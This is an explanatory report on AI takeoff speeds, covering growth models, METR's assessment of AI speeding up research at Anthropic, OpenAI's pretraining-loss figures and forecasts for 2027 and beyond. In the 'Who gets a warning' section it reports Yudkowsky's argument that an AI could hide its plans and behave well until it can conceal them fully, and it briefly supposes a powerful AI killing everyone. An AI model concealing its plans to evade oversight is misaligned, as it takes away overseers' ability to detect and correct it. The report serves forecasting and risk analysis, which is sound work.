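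Each of these can happen without the others. If AI improved tenfold every month along a smooth curve, the takeoff would be short, but anyone with the data could see it coming. A new invention might put AI five years ahead of its trend overnight, and progress might then return to its old pace. A company that kept its models secret could surprise everyone else even if its progress were steady.

### Bostrom's three speeds

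According to AI Impacts, Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long they last: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In a fast takeoff, he wrote in *Superintelligence*, "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", so people would have to rely on precautions they had already taken.

His formula for the speed divides effort by difficulty, which he called *optimization power* and *recalcitrance*:

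rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

If the effort doubles while the problem becomes twice as hard, progress continues at the same speed.

Bostrom expected effort to grow once AI reached human level, because more people would invest in it. He expected it to grow faster still after *crossover*, the point at which an AI system does most of the work of improving itself. Katja Grace used Google to illustrate how far most companies are from that point. If Google made its search engine 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours on searches, the company would save 0.05% of its time, so its next improvement would arrive only 1.0005 times as fast. Grace also objected that the effort put into projects often rises without causing explosive progress, and that Bostrom didn't estimate how much it would rise or where crossover would come.

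A jump would require recalcitrance to fall abruptly. Bostrom thought this could happen if programmers had everything they needed for human-level AI except one insight, and then found it.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

When r is above 1, the quality of AI software in the growth equation becomes infinite at a definite date. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, or *asymptote*. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can keep speeding up without approaching such a line.

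With a fixed amount of compute, the growth equation is dA/dt = c × A<sup>p</sup>, where p = 1 + λ − β. Ord calls this exponent r, but here r already stands for λ/β. The curve has an asymptote when p is above 1, or equivalently when λ/β is above 1. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, p is 1.39.

Ord then allows any rule for growth, dA/dt = f(A). At quality A, a small improvement dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting quality A<sub>0</sub> to infinity gives the date of the asymptote:

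t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A<sub>0</sub> to ∞

If the total time is finite, there is an asymptote; otherwise, software never becomes infinitely good, however fast it improves. With f(A) = A<sup>2</sup> and a starting quality of 1, the total is one unit of time. With f(A) = A, which gives ordinary exponential growth, the total is infinite.

The rule dA/dt = A × log A falls between these two. Its growth rate, log A, keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential, but it never reaches infinity in a finite time. The table compares this rule with Chan and colleagues' example. In both columns the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and for the logarithmic rule A starts at 2.

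| Doublings of software quality | Time with A<sup>1.39</sup> | Time with A × log A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 months | 12 months |
| 9 | 17 months | 15 months |
| 20 | 19 months | 20 months |
| 1,000 | 19 months | 45 months |

Twenty doublings are a millionfold improvement, and up to that point the two rules give similar results. So a takeoff could be very abrupt without an asymptote.

Ord thinks the logarithmic rule could apply if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each became slightly more productive as their numbers grew. But he admits that duplicated work, or ideas getting harder to find, could easily make growth slower than this.

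He also warns that rising growth rates don't necessarily lead to a vertical asymptote. If software improved by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would be about 300 times better after a year but would never reach one.

### How long each round takes

Ord's more important point is that AI improves in rounds. One system helps design its successor, which can start work on the next system only after the company has trained it. He calls the length of a round the *generation time*.

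If every round takes three months, only four fit into a year. Suppose quality starts at 1 and each round adds the square of the current quality. Quality rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 by the end of the first year. After two years it is about 10<sup>52</sup>, which is still finite. If the same rule were written as a continuous equation, quality would reach infinity within three months. With rounds of fixed length there can be no asymptote, however large the gain from each round.

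Now suppose the rounds take 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 months

Infinitely many rounds would finish within six months, and quality would become infinite even if each round added the same small amount. An asymptote therefore depends mainly on the rounds shortening quickly enough. If the nth round took 3/n months (3, 1.5, 1, 0.75 and so on), a hundred rounds would take about 16 months, but there would be no date by which infinitely many had finished.

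If rounds keep halving in length, they soon become impossibly short. The tenth would last about four hours and the twentieth about 15 seconds, while the largest training runs now take three months or more. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis in which Emberson and Edelman expected these runs to stop getting longer by about 2027. That would keep rounds from getting longer but wouldn't shorten them.

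Developers can make some improvements without a new training run. Ord's examples range from a new generation of chipmaking machines, which takes decades, to changes in the software around a model, which an AI could make in seconds. But he expects the very quick improvements to run out soon unless the model itself also gets better. He suggests that an explosion might go through four phases:

1. Software improves exponentially at the pace of human research.
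2. AI shortens the rounds, and growth speeds up.
3. The rounds can't get any shorter, and growth settles into a much faster exponential.
4. Software approaches its limits and levels off.

Even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, which Ord considers dangerous.

Some measures can also reach infinity without AI becoming infinitely capable. Suppose an AI fails once in 100 tasks, later once in 10,000, and finally never. The average time between failures has become infinite, but its success rate has only risen from 99% to 100%. Ord says the length of tasks AI can complete, a common measure of progress, has much the same problem.

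### How far research can be divided

More researchers could shorten each round, but only if they can share the work. In the growth equation, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast, so a round that used to take three months takes about two hours.

Phil Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't hold for arbitrarily large numbers. For example, he says that no number of today's engineers, with today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator would help by letting them test many changes at once. Trammell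 calls such tools *parallelization technology*, and also includes the software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

AI research has similar limits. During a training run, many calculations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or better methods to finish each one sooner. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work and combine what they learned. Copies of one model tend to share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But AI researchers can share their notes and code immediately, so switching from people to AI might bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together.

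Trammell describes three possible outcomes once AI has taken over the research:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the supply of research labour and equipment | The standard equation still applies |
| More slowly than that supply, but faster than the technology under study | An explosion occurs, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Progress is faster but doesn't keep accelerating |

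Past estimates of r above 1 therefore aren't enough to show that an explosion will happen. Hardly anyone has studied how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as how to train a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

Neither Ord's argument nor Trammell's rules out a takeoff within months. If rounds stopped getting shorter once they reached a week, but each still doubled software quality, a year of weekly rounds would bring 52 doublings, or a 4.5 × 10<sup>15</sup>-fold improvement. That is close to the highest limit in Davidson and Houlden's forecast.

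### Does a slightly worse AI always come first?

A takeoff can be short without involving a jump. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects a "slow" takeoff, which he defines as one where the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in any single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year. The world economy now takes about 25 years to double, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

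Christiano argues that a worse version of any very powerful AI should come first, because worse versions are easier to build. He expects that version to have almost as large an effect, so the world will already have changed enormously when the very powerful AI arrives. He says this reasoning has a great record in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Economic history also mostly supports him. The equivalent pattern there is that world output doubles over some period only after doubling over a period four times as long. AI Impacts found that output had probably broken this pattern only before 3000 BC.

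A takeoff that is slow by this definition could still feel very fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* imagines AI that can replace human workers perfectly and whose output triples every year. If human output stays at 1, total output grows like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
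| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

If human output grows a little, the economy more than doubles in the first four years and doubles again in the fifth. That meets Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, although growth looks almost normal until the second year.

Yudkowsky replied to a longer version of the argument in 2021. He agreed that every invention has forerunners, but disputed that a forerunner with 95% of the technology has anything like 95% of the effect. He argued that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but haven't got 10% of the way to the Moon.

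Christiano considers this the best argument for a jump. He still finds it weak, because evolution didn't select chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers will try to make even early AI as useful as possible. Yudkowsky answered that evolution hadn't selected humans for science either. He concluded that a fairly small change in a brain can bring many abilities at once, and that the same might be true of an AI.

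He also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it grows. After 10,000 rounds, the number of neutrons has fallen by a factor of about 22,000 in the first reaction and risen by about the same factor in the second. An AI slightly too weak to sustain its own improvement might look much less dangerous than one just strong enough. But a reactor can get through 10,000 rounds in minutes, while 10,000 rounds of self-improvement at three months each would take 2,500 years. Crossing such a threshold would cause a sudden takeoff only if AI gained much more in each round or the rounds became much shorter.

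Yudkowsky's other examples include DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players much sooner than past progress suggested. Christiano expects jumps like that mainly in areas where nobody has spent much money before. Companies already spend heavily on general AI, so a sudden increase in investment is now less likely to cause a jump.

The two also disagreed about the economy. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow institutions to keep weaker AI from raising world output much, so economic growth could look normal until a far more powerful AI killed everyone. Each of them looks partly right so far. Weaker AI did come first, and it already does a good deal of AI research, but world output is growing far more slowly than 19% a year. If AI goes far beyond human ability in the next few years, the economy may not have time for a four-year doubling first. The takeoff could then count as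 fast by Christiano's definition even if AI never improved in a sudden jump. Christiano gave this kind of fast takeoff about a 30% chance.

### Small gains that make a task possible

*Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, argues that a small gain in ability can turn an impossible task into an easy one. A weak programmer might make a plan with twice as many steps as necessary and spend twice as long as necessary on each, so the work takes four times as long. On a big project such inefficiencies multiply, and the programmer may never finish.

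The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of steps in a task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the task in only 0.6% of its attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. An improvement of less than five percentage points, as measured by a researcher testing single steps, would therefore take the AI from useless to fairly reliable for a customer.

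According to the essay, AI as a whole probably won't jump in this way, because tasks differ in difficulty and AI should master them one after another. The essay predicts that AI will master the hardest parts of AI research late.

Full automation of AI research might still cause a jump. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research is ten times as fast. At 99% it is a hundred times as fast, and at 100% human speed no longer limits it. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected human time to "drop out" as a constraint once AI was good enough. Christiano expects a smaller effect, because people will be contributing only a little by the time companies take them out of the process. Compute, which came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews, could also remain a constraint.

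### Less than a year without a jump

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model of takeoff for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on AI risk. The model assumes that AI improves continuously as developers use more compute and better software. He measured takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks people do at work, weighted by economic value, to when it could automate all of them.

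Davidson's best guess was that this would take 10,000 times as much *effective compute*, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. He considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. Without help from AI, effective compute would grow about tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. When he included AI speeding up the research, his best guess fell to five years.

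He then ran the model with many combinations of assumptions. The median takeoff lasted about three years, but one in ten lasted less than about ten months. In many of these short takeoffs, developers needed only a small increase in compute and got it quickly by using a larger share of the world's AI chips for a single training run. In others, AI was already doing much of the research when the takeoff began.

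Davidson also expected AI to go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year. Human-level AI would increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold, and he estimated that software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. Later estimates put the efficiency gain at about threefold a year, which would make takeoff shorter. But his model left out many of the delays in training AI and putting it to use. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* points out that a takeoff people call "slow" because it has no jump can still be fast.

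### Who gets a warning

Smooth progress can still take the public by surprise, because employees of an AI company may watch a model improve every day while the public sees only finished releases. If a company released a model every six months while its research ran ten times faster than today, each release would bring five years' worth of progress at today's pace. Ord worries that such large steps would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI. The public may also learn of a change late. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures showing that its progress had sped up sharply early that year.

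AI might hide the warning signs. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to conceal 95% of its plans would have good reason to behave well, since people would probably catch it if it didn't, while an AI able to conceal all of them could act on them. The AI that is slightly worse at concealment would then come first, as Christiano expects, but would give no useful warning.

Even with complete data, regulators might not be able to tell in advance whether an explosion was coming. Accelerating progress can slow down again, and when r is close to 1, a small measurement error can reverse the forecast. Ord therefore suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times, both for the main training run and for the later training in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. If these times kept getting shorter, regulators would know that the feedback loop was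 speeding up, even if the latest model didn't seem remarkable.

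## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

AI companies don't yet report their generation times, but in late 2026 two of them let outsiders see data that such companies usually keep secret. Anthropic opened some of its records to an independent team, and OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text. Progress had sped up at both companies, but it is harder to show that AI was the reason.

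### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

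The main measurement uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic's version, called AECI, also covers models that the company hasn't released. METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

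According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a page of comments on LessWrong, the new pace on METR's graph is about 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier pace was about 15. On Epoch AI's index, doubling software quality is worth an estimated 4.5 points. If Anthropic's index has the same scale, 15 points is roughly equivalent to a tenfold increase in software quality or compute, and 29 points to a nearly 90-fold increase.

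The estimate depends heavily on the method. METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were nearer 1.3 or 3. Fewer benchmarks are now hard enough to tell Anthropic's models apart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. All these scores come from well-specified tasks, so they may be a poor guide to performance on messier work.

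Anthropic's unreleased models continue the steeper trend, which makes it hard to believe that the company made one big jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that somebody could argue for that view from the public models alone. The result also surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

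METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

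Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to put it together. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

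METR disclosed that one member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could later lose access to companies for criticizing the redactions.

### Cotra's estimate of a tenfold gain in labour

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 forecast of transformative AI, now works at METR. She took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

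Suppose that more training compute and better software each used to supply one unit of AI progress a year. For total progress to double from two units to four while compute still supplies one, software has to supply three, which is triple its earlier rate. If software used to supply two thirds of progress, it would have to speed up 2.5 times. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

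Better software takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, so research effort is the square root of their product. If compute stays the same, making research 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy improvements faster, so the gain in labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra puts the gain after several months of this at perhaps 10 times, though she says it could be much more or less. She means that each researcher gets as much done as if they had ten days for every day that passes, which is more than a team of ten would do, because ten people get in one another's way.

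The second step is the least certain. If labour has an exponent of two thirds instead of one half, the gain needed falls to between 3 and 5 times. If the exponent is one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, the gain needed rises to between 8 and 27 times. The top of that range is hard to believe, so anyone who thinks experiments are a severe bottleneck should also doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration.

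Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate. But self-reports have looked too high before. When Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said AI was very unlikely to have helped as much as if everyone worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings. If that judgement and Cotra's are both right, the gain grew from under 4 times to about 10 times in just over half a year.

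The size of the acceleration also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's estimate of 1.9 is just short of two, but the uncertainty is much larger than the gap. The policy also has an early warning threshold, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed it by mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

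### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

AI progress had already sped up once for a reason that had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures of progress. It fitted eight kinds of curve to past scores, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a definite date, then checked how well each predicted the next six months of results, which had been held back.

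Three of the four measures had clearly accelerated. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several curves that keep getting steeper fitted nearly as well, so it was impossible to tell from the data whether progress was still accelerating.

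The fourth measure, based on programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers hadn't trained them much for such conditions. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models directly on the tasks. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

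nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments that began that year, used this history to question METR's explanation. The acceleration of 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. If reasoning had doubled the pace of the whole field and AI researchers had then doubled it again, some company should now be moving four times as fast as before. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once. So Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did.

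That explanation fits the public data at least as well as METR's. METR partly allows for it, since it thinks other factors contributed to the change in late 2025, but it believes AI is now the main cause of the acceleration. Future scores should help decide between the two explanations. OpenAI's scores rose along a roughly straight line after its acceleration. If Anthropic's acceleration was of the same kind, its line should stay straight too, whereas it should get steeper if increasingly capable AIs are speeding up the research.

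On LessWrong, dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before, fits quite well. dprkay thinks the acceleration was probably about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. Hiring may be part of the cause. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's assessment, two mentioned it, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic removed, leaving only the description "non-AI factor".

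### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, the loss for that token is −ln p. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over many tokens. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 60% gives 0.51.

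In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that OpenAI's newest model assigned to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

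Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from compute and data, suggest that each further reduction in loss of the same size should take a larger increase in compute than the last.

The low rate before 2026 also needs explaining. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, despite being almost three years apart. The exception was GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, which already did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came mostly from later stages of training and the change to reasoning models.

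In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks most of the acceleration came from OpenAI fixing its pretraining problems, which let it apply accumulated research and extra compute in a few quick steps. OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to make its pretraining runs bigger, but had kept buying chips throughout. In about March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research arriving at the same time. The timing fits, since the next major pretrained model seems to have followed five or six months later, and outsiders think the largest runs take three or four months.

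By this account, OpenAI released a backlog of ordinary human research along with a hardware overhang. AI may still have contributed, and gw argues only that other explanations have to do better than this one, not that it is right. If it is right, the fall in loss should slow when the backlog runs out. If loss is still falling at 0.156 a year in late 2027, that would be much harder to explain without help from AI.

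The graph's shape could also be partly an artefact, a possibility Toby Ord has raised. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small. It also changed how its models divide text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024, and its figures may not correct for that. The newer method packs more text into each token, which makes each one harder to predict. Without a correction, the graph would understate progress before 2026 and exaggerate the later acceleration. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the whole pattern.

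Even an accurate loss curve can miss large gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. At Anthropic's current pace, a 22-point gain takes nine months.

Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which shows the company's loss curve beside OpenAI's. Loss falls over time in both. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, values loss as a research tool because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on limits to loss and not cross each one until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan supports shared limits but sees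 drawbacks in basing them on loss. As Lorica explains, companies could respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, or by using the time to find better training methods.

### How much of the research AI does

Benchmark scores and loss show how fast models improve. To estimate how much of that improvement comes from AI's own work, researchers also try to measure what AI contributes to research inside AI companies.

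Anthropic reports that AI accounts for over 80% of its approved code and does 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision, but these shares are hard to convert into a speedup. If the 26% took no time and people did everything else at their old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speedup would also require people to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast with AI's help. These calculations assume that the mix of work hasn't changed, but AI also does jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do, which raises its share without saving anybody time.

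Output per person has the same weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

Randomised experiments would be better evidence, but they are becoming hard to run. METR has asked software developers to do some tasks with AI and others without it. By early 2026 a growing number refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and the developers who benefit most from AI were probably among them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered. Some developers run several AI agents at once, so nobody can say exactly how long they spent on each task. METR thinks AI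 helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but the experiment gives only very weak evidence of how much.

METR has also proposed comparing AI with people by what each achieves for the same money. An AI agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which it and human experts would make equal progress on a problem. The agent is better value only below that budget. Current agents do well at first but soon run out of good ideas. Running the same agent again doesn't help much, because it tends to find the same improvements.

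METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Entrants had cut the time to about 86 seconds by March 2026. METR interviewed two experienced entrants and estimated that each further 1% reduction takes about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,400. It then gave several AI agents more than $10,000 each to spend, mostly on experiments. The older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements. The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, little more than the value of the human work needed for a 1% improvement.

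Those results suggest that the agents of mid-2026 couldn't do much of this kind of research by themselves. People who work with AI could still gain a lot, since a person can supply the ideas and let the agent test them. The speedrun is also far smaller than a commercial training run, and companies have since built better models.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), by Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues, estimates that research productivity rises by roughly 9% for each point on Epoch AI's index, less than the 15% needed for a self-sustaining loop.

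METR's newer figures allow a crude update. If Cotra's tenfold gain in labour built up evenly over the past year, while Anthropic's index rose 29 points, labour grew about 8% for each point. If the whole gain came in the second half of the year, the figure is about 17%, which is above the threshold for the loop to sustain itself. But Cotra assumes that experiments matter as much as labour, so ten times the labour makes research only about three times as productive. That lowers the two figures to 4% and 8%, both of which would be below the threshold.

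Tom Davidson goes through the loop one link at a time. In Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, he concludes that the assessment is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow:

- *Better AI gives more research labour.* This link is much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate rise in scores brought a large rise in labour.
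- *More labour gives more research effort.* This one is somewhat stronger. Progress doubled although compute wasn't growing any faster, which contradicts the strictest views about compute bottlenecks. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, and some algorithms may work only on ever larger computers.
- *More effort gives better AI.* This is a little stronger, because part of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, as it did with reinforcement learning.

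Davidson adds that people who doubt AI's role have to conclude instead that the last link is stronger than they believed, since something made progress faster. That doesn't quite follow, because if Anthropic or OpenAI was catching up after a delay, the pace could double for a year without any link being stronger than believed.

### From mathematics to AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his AI timelines in November 2026, and a major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, or further. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. According to Lorica, Pachocki believes a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027,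 with AI contributing to them.

The comparison is reasonable in some ways. AI research involves a lot of mathematics and programming, and a model that can find a new proof might also find a better training method. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 also showed how abruptly a field can change.

The big difference is the time and compute needed to check an idea, which are small for most proofs but can be very large for a new pretraining method. Better ways to run a finished model, or to train it after pretraining, often take less time and compute to test, so a rapid series of improvements would probably start there. But progress may stall even when ideas are easy to test. In the NanoGPT speedrun, each attempt takes under two minutes and has a clear score, yet the agents METR tested soon stopped finding improvements. Those agents were weaker than the model that solved the mathematical problems,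 so a new test could easily give a different result.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's acceleration is several months ahead of that scenario. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 cites evidence that AI is already speeding up one company's research as the main reason for moving the group's forecasts earlier. All the forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development down. Before the update, the earliest forecast gave such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

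Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reaches a similar date for the automation of research by a simpler method, extending the trend in Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does. If the trend held, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but she calls this a naive extrapolation. The calculation depends on a doubling being the first stage of a continuing process, though the doubling might have several causes.

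Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is more cautious. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. He is less sceptical than these estimates may suggest, because a 20% chance within about two years is high for somebody whose median date is 14 years away.

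Davidson is less confident of an intelligence explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be, and thinks it may or may not happen. But he expects AI progress to become two to three times faster once AI research is fully automated, even if it never accelerates again, and he doesn't think society can handle that.

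## Whether faster AI would speed up chips, robots and factories

AI companies can improve their software on chips they already own, but somebody has to build any additional chips, robots or power stations. The loop joining the two claims about AI therefore depends on how quickly cheaper engineering would lead to more machines, which could then do more engineering.

### Three loops with very different waits

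In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought separate three ways for AI to produce more AI. It can improve AI software, design better chips, or help to make more chips. In today's industry, a round of each takes very roughly this long:

| Loop | What each round requires | Length of a round |
|---|---|---|
| Software | New code or data, and often a training run | Hours to several months |
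| Chip design | A new design, test chips, and production in existing plants | A year or more |
| Chip production | New plants, machines and power supplies | Several years |

The gains multiply. If software becomes twice as efficient, each chip becomes twice as fast and the number of chips doubles, developers have eight times as much effective compute.

An AI that designed a chip in an afternoon would shorten only part of each round of chip development, because a batch of advanced chips takes about three months to manufacture. Ord's point about generation times therefore matters even more for hardware than for software. If a round takes three years, the loop can't cause an explosion within one year, however large the gain from each round.

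### How the loops help one another

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these loops in the whole economy. In the model, progress in one kind of research makes other kinds more productive, and higher output pays for more research. If these effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising.

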